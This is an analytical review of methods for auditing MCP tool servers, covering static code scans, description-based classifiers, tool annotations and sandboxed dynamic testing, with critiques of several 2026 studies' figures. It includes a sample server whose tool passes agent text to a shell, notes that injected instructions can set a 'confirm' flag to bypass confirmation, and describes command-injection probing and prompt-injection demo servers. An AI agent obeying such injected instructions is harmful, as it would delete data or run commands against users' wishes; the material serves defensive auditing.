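The action is the easiest of the four fields in a complete label to read from source code. When a server starts a process, deletes a file or contacts a website, a line in its own code or in a library calls the operating system. An auditor can look for such lines without running the program, which is called static analysis.

Static analysis also covers servers that testers can't start, including more than half of the packages Afsar tried to launch. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tried both methods on 100 popular repositories. Reading the source yielded 588 tools from 36 repositories, and asking running servers for their tool lists yielded 539 tools from 35. The source supplied a description for only 377 of its 588 tools, while every tool on a running server had one.

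### Scanning a ten-line server

The simplest scan looks for calls to functions on a prepared list. The server below has two tools and uses FastMCP, a Python interface for writing MCP servers.

```python
import subprocess
from mcp.server.fastmcp import FastMCP
server = FastMCP("demo")
@server.tool()
def disk_space() -> str:
    return subprocess.run(["df", "-h"], capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
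@server.tool()
def run_command(command: str) -> str:
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
server.run()
```

The line `@server.tool()` is a decorator that registers the function below it as a tool. `disk_space` runs `df -h`, a command that reports free disk space. `run_command` passes the shell whatever text the agent sends.

The scanner first parses the file into a syntax tree. Each node stands for one part of the program, such as a function, a call or a fixed piece of text. For the last line of `disk_space`, the tree contains a return statement with a call inside it. The call node contains the function, `run` from `subprocess`; its main argument, a list of two fixed strings; and two settings that make Python collect the output as text.

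Next, the scanner resolves names. The first line of the file imports `subprocess`, Python's standard module for starting other programs, so `subprocess.run` refers to the `run` function in that module. If the developer had written `import subprocess as sp`, the call would read `sp.run`, and the scanner would have to check the import line to recognise it.

The scanner then visits every call in the tree and looks up its full name in a signature list, which assigns sensitive functions to categories. It finds two calls to `subprocess.run`, which the list categorizes as system access, and records the file and line of each. It ignores `server.run()`, which only starts the server. A plain text search for `run(` would have flagged that line too. Finally, the scanner reduces its matches to a single entry recording that this server has system access.

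The entry is correct only because of `run_command`, since the agent can't change any part of the command in `disk_space`. If the developer deleted `run_command`, the server would no longer give an agent a shell, but its entry would stay the same.

### Li and colleagues' scan of MCP Market

Li and colleagues ran a scan of this kind on 2,562 servers from one registry, MCP Market, and sorted machine resources into file, network, system and memory classes. Their crawler followed each listing to its repository, downloaded the code and removed duplicates. Their program then discarded temporary files and the folders where Python and JavaScript projects keep installed libraries. It used separate parsers for Python, JavaScript and Java, and matched the calls it found against a signature list. Where a parser failed, the program searched the code as plain text with regular expressions.

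The scan found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and memory calls in 25 (1%). A server can have several kinds of calls, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The 48% covers more than servers with shell access. Li and colleagues' system class includes environment variables as well as processes, and servers commonly read their API keys from environment variables, so the figure may include servers that never start a process. It also includes servers that start a process but give the agent no control over what that process does, like the ten-line example without `run_command`.

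Li and colleagues had to look at individual servers to find out what a match meant in practice, and they describe three. One of them, blog-publisher, manages a blog by running Git commands on the user's machine with `subprocess.run()`, and it copies files with `shutil.copy()`. The researchers found that it did not sanitize its inputs, so someone could insert their own commands. The two function names alone would not have revealed that. The researchers do not report checking a larger sample of matches by hand, so the error rate of their scan is unknown.

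### Do less popular servers hold more power?

Li and colleagues also compared servers by GitHub stars. They report that servers with 0 to 10 stars made 1,837 sensitive API calls, far more than any other group, and conclude that less popular servers contain more aggressive functions.

This conflicts with the paper's own totals, which show that the table counts servers, although its heading says API calls. The totals for the six star groups add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the study. The network figures add up to 1,438 and the system figures to 1,237, which are the numbers of affected servers. The 1,837 is the number of servers with 0 to 10 stars, the largest group because most servers have few stars.

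Dividing each figure by the size of its group gives the share of servers with each kind of call:

| GitHub stars | Servers | Network | System | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

System access becomes more common as stars increase, from 834 of 1,837 servers (45%) in the lowest group to 43 of 47 (91%) in the group with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. File access also rises, but network access has no steady trend. The lowest group makes up 72% of the collection and 67% of the servers with system access. The top groups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the 47-server group runs from about 80% to 97%.

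This doesn't mean that the tools on popular servers are more powerful. Popular projects tend to be larger, and a scan that asks whether a repository contains at least one sensitive call will say yes more often as the repository grows. Suppose each source file had a 2% chance of containing a system call, independently of the others. A repository with *n* files would then contain at least one with probability

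1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 33% for 20 files and 98% for 200. Some very popular repositories are also general products with an MCP server attached, and most of their code has nothing to do with the tools. To compare the tools themselves, the scan would have to ignore calls that no tool can reach, and Li and colleagues do not describe such a step.

The study's breakdown by type of server has the same labelling problem. The total for API Development is 511 "calls", but its four resource figures add up to 589, which makes sense only if the total counts servers and some servers appear under several resources. Developer Tools and API Development, which Li and colleagues call the most API-intensive categories, are mainly the largest specific ones. System calls appear in 54% of Developer Tools servers and 38% of API Development servers, compared with 81% (62 of 77) in Security & Testing and 72% (48 of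 67) in Deployment & DevOps. The category totals add up to 2,617, so some servers probably belong to more than one category.

A study of a different risk also gives little reason to treat popularity as a sign of safety. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 6,137 servers check who is calling them and found insecure authorization in 46.4%. The problem remained common among highly starred servers. The study separately examined 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

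### Matches that give the agent no power

Small changes to the ten-line server show how the number of matches can come apart from what an agent can do:

| Change to the server | Matches | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Run any command |
| Delete `run_command` | 1 | See free disk space |
| Delete only the decorator above `run_command` | 2 | See free disk space |
| Move both `subprocess.run` calls into a separately installed package | 0 | Run any command |

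When the decorator is missing, a scan can still match `run_command` in the file, but the agent can't reach it because the server no longer offers it as a tool and nothing else calls it. Repositories contain a lot of unreachable code, including test suites, installation scripts, build scripts and abandoned features. A scan that treats every file alike will count all of it toward the agent's capabilities.

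No study in this area measures how many matched calls in tool servers are unreachable. Research on a related problem suggests that the number could be large. *CAPE* (2026) examined 6,138 reports of known vulnerabilities in the packages that 30 software projects had installed. In 2,656 of them (43.3%), the project's code had no path to the vulnerable package. The average was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python projects. These figures cannot be used to correct Li and colleagues' results, because they describe flaws in installed packages rather than calls in a server's own code, and Li and colleagues removed most installed packages before scanning.

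A call can also be reachable but have fixed arguments, as in `disk_space`. When every argument is a constant, a scanner could detect this directly from the syntax tree and put the call in a separate class. Fixed arguments are harder to detect when their values first pass through variables, settings or other functions.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, built a tool that traces an agent's input through a server's code. It produced 549 groups of suspicious findings from 15,452 repositories, and the researchers rejected 216 of them on first review. In 122 of the rejected cases, the input did not control the target of the operation, and in another 53, the target was fixed or came only from the configuration. These 175 cases make up nearly a third of the 549, even though the tool was supposed to filter them out. A scanner that only matches function names has no such filter and would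 probably include a larger share of them. However, Hou and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and a reviewer who only wanted to know whether a tool can start a process would have kept some of these cases.

Fixed commands can still give an agent power. A tool that always runs `npm test` starts whatever test script the project's files define, so an agent that can also edit those files can choose what runs. A scanner that discarded every call with constant arguments would miss this.

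### Calls that the scan misses

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The server still runs any command the agent sends, but the call to `subprocess.run` is now in an installed package rather than in the server's own files. A scan that skips installed packages, as Li and colleagues' does, finds nothing. The earlier version of `git_add`, which relied on GitPython, was such a case.

A scanner that also matched calls in the installed packages would find process launches in nearly every JavaScript project, even servers that only look up the weather. Projects that use npm install large collections of tools for building and checking code, and the finished program never calls most of them. *CAPE* gives this as one reason why so many of the JavaScript reports were unreachable.

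One compromise is to add the packages' important functions to the signature list instead of scanning the packages themselves. A call to GitPython's staging function would then count as file access. This works for well-known libraries, but someone has to know about each one and keep the list up to date.

Developers can also rename functions. In 60 of the 118 vulnerable paths that Hou and colleagues confirmed, the dangerous call was to `execAsync`. Node has no built-in function of that name. Developers usually create it by wrapping Node's `exec`, which runs a shell command. A scanner that looks only for `exec` will miss these calls unless it follows the assignment that created the new name.

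Scanners can't always parse source files into a syntax tree. Huang and colleagues tested their scanner, mcp-sec-audit, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static analysis detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it couldn't parse JavaScript properly.

Li and colleagues' fallback to regular expressions avoids such complete failures, but a regular expression can match a function name inside a comment or an error message. It can also confuse functions that share a name. In JavaScript, `pattern.exec(text)` searches text, while `exec(command)` from Node's `child_process` module starts a shell. A search for `exec(` matches both, while a parser that tracks where each name comes from can tell them apart.

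If Li and colleagues' JavaScript parser did not support TypeScript, their program may have fallen back on text patterns for a large part of the collection. They mention no separate parser for TypeScript, which adds type annotations that an ordinary JavaScript parser rejects. TypeScript projects made up 32% of the repositories that Hou and colleagues analysed. Li and colleagues do not report how often their program used text patterns.

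Files that a scanner can't process also affect the percentages. In the study that tested `git_add`, Huang and colleagues obtained static-analysis results for 4,292 servers and flagged possible vulnerabilities in 2,818. Those 2,818 are 66% of the servers with results but 13.4% of the 21,097 listings in the catalogue. The lower percentage counts the 16,805 listings without results as if the scan had found no vulnerabilities in them.

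Because the errors run in both directions, Li and colleagues' 48% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of servers that let an agent start processes. An auditor could correct it by checking a random sample of flagged servers and another of unflagged ones by hand. Let *f* be the share of servers that the scan flags, *a* the share of flagged servers that really give the agent the power, and *b* the share of unflagged servers that give it anyway. Then

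true share = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

Suppose the hand check found *a* = 70% and *b* = 10%, two rates invented for this example. With *f* = 48%, the true share would be about 39%. Leaving out *b* would lower the estimate to 34%, so the auditor has to check unflagged servers as well.

### Starting from the tools

A scanner can avoid unreachable matches by finding the tools first and following their calls to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. In the ten-line server, the graph starts at `disk_space` and `run_command`, and both lead to `subprocess.run`. Without the decorator, `run_command` is no longer a starting point, so the scanner no longer reports its match.

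The difficulty is that developers register tools in many ways. Huang and colleagues, in their study of who may call a server, note that MCP servers have no standard entry points that a scanner can rely on. Hou and colleagues read 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects to see how they did it:

| How the server offers its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
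| Declares each tool directly, as in the ten-line server | 54 | 30 |
| Calls a separate registration function | 1 | 14 |
| Handles the protocol's list and call requests itself | 13 | 44 |
| Uses another method, a mixture, or none that the researchers recognised | 32 | 12 |

A scanner that recognised only the decorator would therefore find the tools in about half of the Python projects. Servers that handle the protocol's requests themselves often pass every call through one function, which uses the tool's name to choose what to run. Some even build the name of the function at runtime. In Python, `getattr(self, f"handle_{name}")` looks up the function named `handle_` followed by the tool's name. Because the function's full name doesn't appear in this code, the call graph may omit the link to it, and a dangerous function reached only through that link would look unreachable.

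Hou and colleagues tested how much their program's results depend on finding the tools. They switched off the step that finds them and reran the program on a set of findings they had already reviewed. Total findings fell from 859 to 636, and confirmed findings fell by about a third, from 424 to 287. The program can still recover some findings without that step, so the loss doesn't equal the share of servers with unusual registration. It does suggest that a scan that starts from the tools may raise fewer false alarms but miss more calls.

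In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (2026, in Chinese), Zhang, Feng and colleagues used this approach to count sensitive calls. They collected 1,609 servers with more than 20 GitHub stars and drew 200 at random. Their program looked for the usual ways of registering tools in Python and TypeScript. It then built a call graph for each tool with CodeQL, which turns source code into a queryable database, and listed every call to an outside library or service.

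For each outside call, the researchers in this study gave a language model the surrounding code and the file's imports and asked whether the call involved a privilege, rather than checking it against a fixed signature list. They reviewed the answers by hand, which is why they analysed only 200 servers. The method can recognise functions that few people would think to put on a list, such as `place_market_order()`, which trades on a user's behalf. Its results depend on the judgement of the model and the reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that functions chosen while the program runs can leave gaps in the call graph.

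The study found 2,923 tools across 200 servers, with an average of 40.74 privileged calls per server, or 2.79 per tool. Amazon's server for its cloud platform, AWS, raises the average considerably. It has more than 400 tools and makes over 2,000 of the roughly 8,150 calls. The other 199 servers average fewer than 31 calls each.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tool should ideally make one privileged call, and they take the average of 2.79 as a sign that many tools have more privilege than they need. But the number of calls is a poor measure of power. A tool that looks up a customer's record and then corrects the address makes two calls to do one job, while `run_command` can do almost anything with one call.

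Of the calls, 40% fetch public content from the internet and 24% read private data from remote services or databases. Another 11% (902 calls) fall under "arbitrary command execution". This category doesn't measure shell access alone, because it includes reading and writing local files as well as `subprocess.run()`, and one of its examples is `os.remove()`, which deletes a file. The 11% can't be compared with Li and colleagues' 48% because it is a share of calls, not of servers. The two studies also cover quite different servers, since 72% of Li and colleagues' collection had 10 stars or fewer.

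*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) analyses Python servers in still more detail. Besides CodeQL, it uses Joern, which combines a program's syntax, the order in which its statements run and the way data moves between them into one graph. The researchers wrote 54 queries for this graph, based on a public list of common software weaknesses. These queries can find flaws that a list of function names would miss, but they are less useful for counting capabilities, because a tool can run any command it receives without containing a flaw they would detect.

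Padilla points out that even a complete call graph leaves out limits that take effect only when the server runs. The rights attached to a server's credentials are one such limit. Of the 200 servers in Zhang and colleagues' sample, 95 (47.5%) relied on an API token, and nine used an account's password.

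## Reading capabilities from tool names, descriptions and schemas

An auditor can classify tools by capability using only their names, descriptions and schemas. This works even for remote servers whose code is private, which a code scanner can't analyze. It also works for any programming language and doesn't require starting the server if its documentation lists the tools, so it suits collections of a hundred thousand tools or more.

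### One contract, two classifiers

Suppose a server sends this contract for one of its tools:

```json
{
  "name": "archive_project",
  "description": "Pack a project folder into a zip file and remove the original.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

A keyword classifier compares the words in the contract with prepared lists. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, wrote such rules to find destructive tools, which they define as tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Their program flags a tool if its name contains a verb such as `delete`, `drop` or `send` and doesn't begin with a reading verb such as `get`. It also flags tools that the developer has annotated as destructive, tools whose description mentions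 that the action is permanent, and tools whose code contains a confirmation step. These rules would probably miss `archive_project`, although it deletes a folder. A rule that checks parameter names would at least match `path` and record that the tool touches files.

A language model can use the whole sentence when it classifies a tool. Stein gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tool's name, description and input schema, along with the server's name and description and a summary of its README. The prompt also listed three numbered classes, perception (1), reasoning (2) and action (3), each with subclasses that Stein calls functionality. The action subclasses include computer use (3.2), code execution (3.3) and software extensions such as calendars (3.4). The prompt ended with four examples, including `get_database_records` as 1.1 and `execute_trade` as 3.4. The model had to reply with a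 number, or with "None" if the case was unclear.

The model would probably classify `archive_project` as 3.3, because the prompt lists file operations under code execution and the tool's description mentions removing a folder. The first digit makes it an action tool. If the developer had described it as "Tidy up a finished project", the model would have had to guess the category from the name and a parameter called `path`.

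### Stein's 177,436 tools

Stein began with 73,338 candidate servers. Most came from a GitHub search for repositories with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, README or tags. Others came from the Smithery registry and two well-known server lists. Stein removed duplicates and servers without stars, then used the model to discard documentation pages and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, and 16,956 of those servers came from GitHub.

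The model also extracted the tools from the README files, so the classifier often worked from a README's description of a tool rather than the definition a running server would send. The extraction prompt had fields for each tool's name and description but not its input schema, so many tools were probably classified without one, even though the later classification prompt had a place for it. The extraction prompt also included an instruction to list every function or capability mentioned, so a feature described in a README could be recorded as a tool.

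To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning, who labelled items without seeing the model's answers. According to the main text, all 14 labelled 100 tools each, but according to the appendix, eight labelled tools and six labelled servers. The raters agreed with the model on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action for 81% of tools, and within that group they agreed on its functionality 85% of the time. Agreement on both labels was therefore about 69%. A count of code-execution tools depends on both, so it is less reliable than a count of action tools.

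Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for the three main classes and 0.5 for functionality, so people were noticeably less consistent about the finer label. These tests compare different readings of the same text, so agreement could be just as high for a tool whose description is wrong.

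### What people publish and what they download

Stein also collected monthly download counts from npm and PyPI for November 2024 to February 2026. The counts cover 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. Measured this way, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the period. For servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

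Stein attributes the growth mainly to general-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved tools that act. Their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so this growth came from a change in what people installed.

The figures for the whole period show how much the choice of weight matters:

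| Class | Share of published tools | Share of use, by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the three) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The two columns cover different tools because most servers have no download data, but this difference probably explains only a small part of the gap. Of all 19,388 servers, 11,174 (58%) have at least one action tool, compared with 2,467 (64%) of the 3,854 servers with download data.

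The rule for counting use has a larger effect. In the formula from the ten-server example, a server's weight *w* becomes its downloads multiplied by its number of tools. Suppose two servers have 1,000 downloads each. One controls a browser through 20 action tools, such as tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, and the other has a single search tool. Action tools then make up 20 of every 21 uses, or 95%, although half the downloads were of the search server. Combining the 20 browser functions into one tool would cut the figure to 50% without changing what any agent can do.

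Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The 13 most popular npm servers, 1% of the total, account for 79.3% of npm downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 42.9%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few of them could affect the results. The early figures also come from a much smaller market, since downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein read each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 or, for newer servers, in February 2026, so the trend reflects people moving between servers with fixed labels and misses any tools that a server gained or lost.

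Stein's measure uses downloads, which don't show how often agents call each tool. If someone installs a file server with two reading tools and two writing tools, the measure records 50% action. If the agent then reads 95 files and writes five, only 5% of its calls are actions. Stein has no data on calls and suggests that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers try out, not which ones run in routine work.

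The rise to 65% is good evidence that people increasingly install tools that change things. But the action class is much broader than shell access, so the figure doesn't measure the share that can run commands.

### Labels that developers supply

Developers can classify their tools through the protocol's annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a host might run a tool labelled read-only from a trusted server without asking the user, so a false label could remove the user's only chance to stop a call. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals for new annotations.

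Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool lists of all 9,234 remote servers in the official registry in late July 2026, without credentials and without calling any tool. They received tools from 4,838 servers. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four annotations on every one of them. Afsar recorded annotations on the local npm servers that started in the random draw, and earlier on a hand-picked set:

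| Collection | Tools | With at least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| Remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Local servers, random draw | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Local servers, hand-picked | About 200 | 58.5% |

About half is therefore a better summary than three quarters. In Afsar's random sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. This suggests that developers, or the software kits they use, usually set annotations for the whole server rather than tool by tool.

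Only 3.1% of the remote tools are explicitly labelled as destructive. Another 26.0% have no annotations, and under the specification such tools count as destructive by default, which raises the share to at least 29%. Neither figure measures what the tools actually do, since many unannotated tools only look things up.

Comparing labels with behaviour requires reading the code or running the tools. Yao and colleagues read code from 1,000 repositories in the official registry, the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random from the rest. Two language models from different companies labelled each sampled tool as destructive or not, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 whose destructiveness they were sure about. In the other five, the models labelled a tool destructive when the people considered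 its action reversible or harmless, so the study probably overcounts destructive tools somewhat.

An estimated 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step in the server. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, because a few repositories with many tools strongly influence the estimate. Another 20% have the annotation but no confirmation step.

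False labels are less common than missing ones. Among the destructive tools that the keyword rules flagged, 5.4% had no confirmation step in the server and carried an annotation marking them as read-only or non-destructive. Including the destructive tools that the rules missed raises this share to at least 10.6%. A host that asked for confirmation before running any tool not marked as safe would therefore catch most destructive tools, but it would also interrupt the user for many harmless ones.

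The same study tested the keyword rules. In 40 of the repositories, the models listed every tool they could find, 1,519 in all, and 319 of them were destructive. The rules flagged 54 of those, or 17%. The program missed 131 of the other 265 because it hadn't found them in the code, a problem that doesn't arise when a running server supplies its own list. It found the remaining 134, but they matched none of the rules. Of the 188 destructive tools that the program found, it flagged only 29%.

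### PolicyLayer's count of destructive tools

PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) applies a keyword classifier to a larger set of about 31,000 tools from 2,031 servers, as of 1 June 2026. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, so it benefits commercially if the ecosystem looks dangerous. It collects tool lists from npm packages, README files and running servers, then classifies each tool by the verb in its name and some extra rules for the input schema.

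By this method, 508 servers (25%) have at least one destructive tool and 600 (29.5%) have at least one tool that executes commands. In total, 42.2% of servers have at least one tool of either kind. Five servers account for 13% of the destructive tools.

PolicyLayer has published its labelled catalogue, so anyone can check individual labels, but the report doesn't include an accuracy test or a full list of the verbs. It marks 74.5% of the labels as high-confidence and 12.5% as verified, without explaining how PolicyLayer verified them.

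Some of the labels look wrong. The report's list of servers with both financial and destructive tools includes two entries for Lichess, a free chess site, with three financial tools each. A server for drawing charts appears among those whose tools all change data. The report describes the execute category as arbitrary commands, but the verb alone can't establish this, because `execute_trade` and `execute_command` begin with the same word and only the second gives an agent a shell.

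The two studies also treat payments differently. PolicyLayer counts `create_payment_link`, a tool in the payments company Stripe's server, among the tools that move money. Stein had a language model rate how independently each server could make payments, on a scale from 0 to 4. Creating a link scores 2, because somebody still has to pay, and executing a payment scores 3 or 4. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Human raters agreed with the model's ratings 83% of the time.

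PolicyLayer's headline claim that 96.1% of tools don't warn the agent about destructive behaviour is misleading, because most of those tools aren't destructive. The company searched all the descriptions for phrases such as "cannot be undone" and found them in 1,208. The remaining 96.1% include every tool that only reads data. By the company's own labels, only about 6% of tools are destructive.

The report also estimates a 94% chance that a set of five servers includes a destructive or command-executing tool. The calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.422)⁵, treats the five as independent random picks from the catalogue. People choose servers for particular jobs, so the true chance depends on which ones they install.

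The 25% and 29.5% are best read as the shares of servers with a tool whose name or schema suggests such a power. Lichess shows that the classifier produces false alarms, and Yao and colleagues' test shows how many tools simple rules can miss. But their rules differ from PolicyLayer's, so we can't use their error rate to adjust PolicyLayer's figures.

### What the contract leaves out

A classifier that relies on tool names, descriptions and schemas will repeat any errors in them, even if it reads them perfectly. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. It counts a tool as inconsistent if the tool's function differs from its description or if it has side effects that the description omits. Of these tools, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description, which leaves a classifier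 with only a name and a schema.

For each of the other 17,030, their program collected the tool's code and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep. A language model then compared the code with the description. The researchers prompted it twice, once to check that the code and description matched and once to look for a mismatch, because the wording of the prompt affected the answers. On real tools that people had labelled, the first prompt found 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. A third prompt settled the cases where the first two disagreed.

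The program judged 1,907 tools inconsistent, or 11.2% of those with a description. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found that 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the unflagged ones were inconsistent. In the formula for correcting a scan, *f* is therefore 11.2%, *a* is 96% and *b* is 2.5%, which gives a true share of about 13%. Because *b* comes from only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 16%.

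These errors can make a server look more or less powerful than it is. The most common kind, 35.4% of the cases, is a description that lists functions the code doesn't have, which would lead an auditor who trusted it to count a power that doesn't exist. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or settings and sending data to an outside address, make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 2.8% of the tools with a description. The researchers illustrate this with an invented tool that a classifier would label as a reading tool because it searches for files by name, but that also opens the searched folder to every user of the machine without declaring it.

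A contract can also change after an auditor has read it. Kraishan found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, and two in five had done so silently. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a client can't look up what changed.

A tool's limits are harder to infer than its effects, because they are usually set in the code or the launch settings. Input schemas can express some limits by listing the permitted values of an argument, such as `orders` and `customers` for a `table` argument, and a classifier could read that list. But the list limits the tool only if the server checks each call against it.

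A safeguard that appears in a schema can give little protection. Some destructive tools run only if the call sets an argument such as `confirm` to true. Yao and colleagues estimate that in 8.9% of destructive tools, the model can satisfy the confirmation step without any answer from the user. An attacker who injects an instruction to delete a file can also inject one to set `confirm` to true.

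## Observing what a running server does

Dynamic analysis means starting a server, calling its tools and recording what happens on the machine. It can reveal what a tool does even when the tool's description is wrong or its code reaches a shell through a package that the scanner skipped. It works only for servers that start, and only about half of the local packages in Afsar's random draw did. It also shows only what a tool did with the inputs it received, so it misses any power that no test input triggers.

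### From a tool call to a label

The auditor starts the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and network rules, so that a harmful call damages only the container. A test client connects to the server as a host would, requests the tool list and builds arguments for each tool from its input schema. While the client calls the tools, a monitor records the server's system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes these calls to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, typically with `openat`, `execve` and `connect` respectively on Linux. Programs in every language depend on system calls, so the monitor doesn't need to analyze the server's code.

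Take the ten-line server with the tools `disk_space` and `run_command`. The client calls `disk_space` without arguments and calls `run_command` with the text `echo audit-7f3`, where `audit-7f3` is a marker that is unlikely to occur by chance. In simplified form, the log would look like this:

| When | System call | Log entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | `openat` | Python's own library files | None |
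| `disk_space` | `execve` | `df -h` | Starts a fixed program |
| `run_command` | `execve` | `/bin/sh -c 'echo audit-7f3'` | Runs commands that the agent chooses |

The marker in the last entry shows that the agent's text reached the shell. Running the server therefore distinguishes two tools that a scan for function names cannot tell apart. It also gives the right answer for the altered versions that the scan got wrong. If the developer moves both calls into an installed package, the log still shows the shell. If the developer deletes the decorator above `run_command`, the tool drops out of the list and the client never calls it.

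Python and Node open many files at start-up, before any tool runs, so an auditor who counted every file access would conclude that every server reads files. The auditor can correct for this by recording a run in which the client calls no tools and subtracting its entries from those of the other runs.

It is hard to generate arguments that make a tool do its usual work. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, the client puts a unique marker in each text field, the location of a planted file in each path field, a small constant in each number field and "true" in each yes-or-no field. Where the schema lists permitted values, the client uses the first. These rules would suit `read_file`, but a tool like `archive_project`, which packs a folder and deletes the original, takes a folder path. Given the path of a planted file, it might only return an error, and the log would then contain a failed attempt and no deletion.

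The client also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest lasting side effects, such as deleting, writing, executing or running, so it would never call `run_command` or `write_file`. This makes the scan safer to repeat, but it misses the powers that matter most in an audit of shell and file access.

The researchers completed a basic scan of 35 of their 100 repositories and reran 33 of those with generated arguments. In 12 of the 33, a planted value from a file, an environment variable or an argument turned up in text that the model would read. These 12 do not necessarily leak secrets, because a tool that only repeats its argument in an error message would meet this test. The test would also miss a tool that compressed or encrypted a secret before returning it, because the program looks only for the planted bytes or a simple decoding of them. The researchers labelled 886 of 1,127 tools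 (79%) as security-sensitive, but they relied on the tools' metadata and did not observe any of the sensitive powers in use.

### Nine vulnerable servers and no harmless ones

The dynamic mode of mcp-sec-audit, Huang and colleagues' scanner, comes closest to the full procedure. It runs the server in a Docker container. The scanner's client completes the protocol's handshake, then fills the tools' arguments with attack strings, such as shell commands and file paths that lead outside a folder. A monitor records system calls, file activity and network connections through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. An analyser maps the log entries to capability families, such as command execution and file access, and the scanner uses these to calculate the server's risk score.

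The researchers tried it on the nine deliberately vulnerable servers where the static rules had caught both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript. The dynamic runs flagged all nine:

| Server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia lookup | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
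| Exposed secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
| Five others | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 each |

The five servers in the last row have little in common. Two demonstrate indirect prompt injection, one offers malicious tools, one imitates another package's name, and one depends on outdated packages. A system call monitor has no obvious way to detect a misleading name or an old dependency, because neither is something a server does. The five identical scores suggest that the monitor recorded the same evidence each time. One plausible source is activity common to all five servers, such as Node's startup, rather than anything specific to their tools.

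Huang and colleagues tested no harmless server, so nobody knows how often the dynamic analysis raises false alarms. A program that flagged everything would also have scored nine out of nine. Testing a JavaScript server whose only tool adds two numbers would have shown whether the score of 60.7 reflects anything more than the use of JavaScript. The scores do vary between the other four servers, which is some evidence that the monitor responds to what a server does. For the code-execution server, the researchers report concrete evidence that a command ran.

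The paper reports an average rise of 36.2 points from static to dynamic scores, but the differences in its own table average 52.2. Most of that rise comes from seven servers whose static scores were zero because the static method had no parser for them. On the two Python servers, which both methods could analyse, the score rose by about 19 points.

The set-up is also demanding because it requires a Linux machine, a container image built by hand, and privileged containers, which have far more access to the underlying machine than ordinary ones. If the untrusted server runs inside the privileged container, the sandbox is weaker than it looks.

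### Testing other people's servers from outside

An auditor can't attach a kernel monitor to a server on someone else's machine, so Padilla, who tested internet-facing servers in July 2026, had to judge them by their replies. One program collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package stores and internet-wide scans, and confirmed each server by completing the MCP handshake. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 distinct servers. A second program then tested 414 of them, as the other 226 had rejected every probe, sent malformed replies or gone offline.

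To look for command injection, the second program sent tools text containing characters that a shell treats specially. It counted three results as signs of success: a reply that contained the text, an unusual delay, or an error message that revealed the interpreter behind the tool. The first sign is weak because, as with the planted markers, a tool can repeat text without executing it. The program flagged 38 of the 414 servers. Padilla reviewed the high-confidence findings by hand but has not measured how often each test is right.

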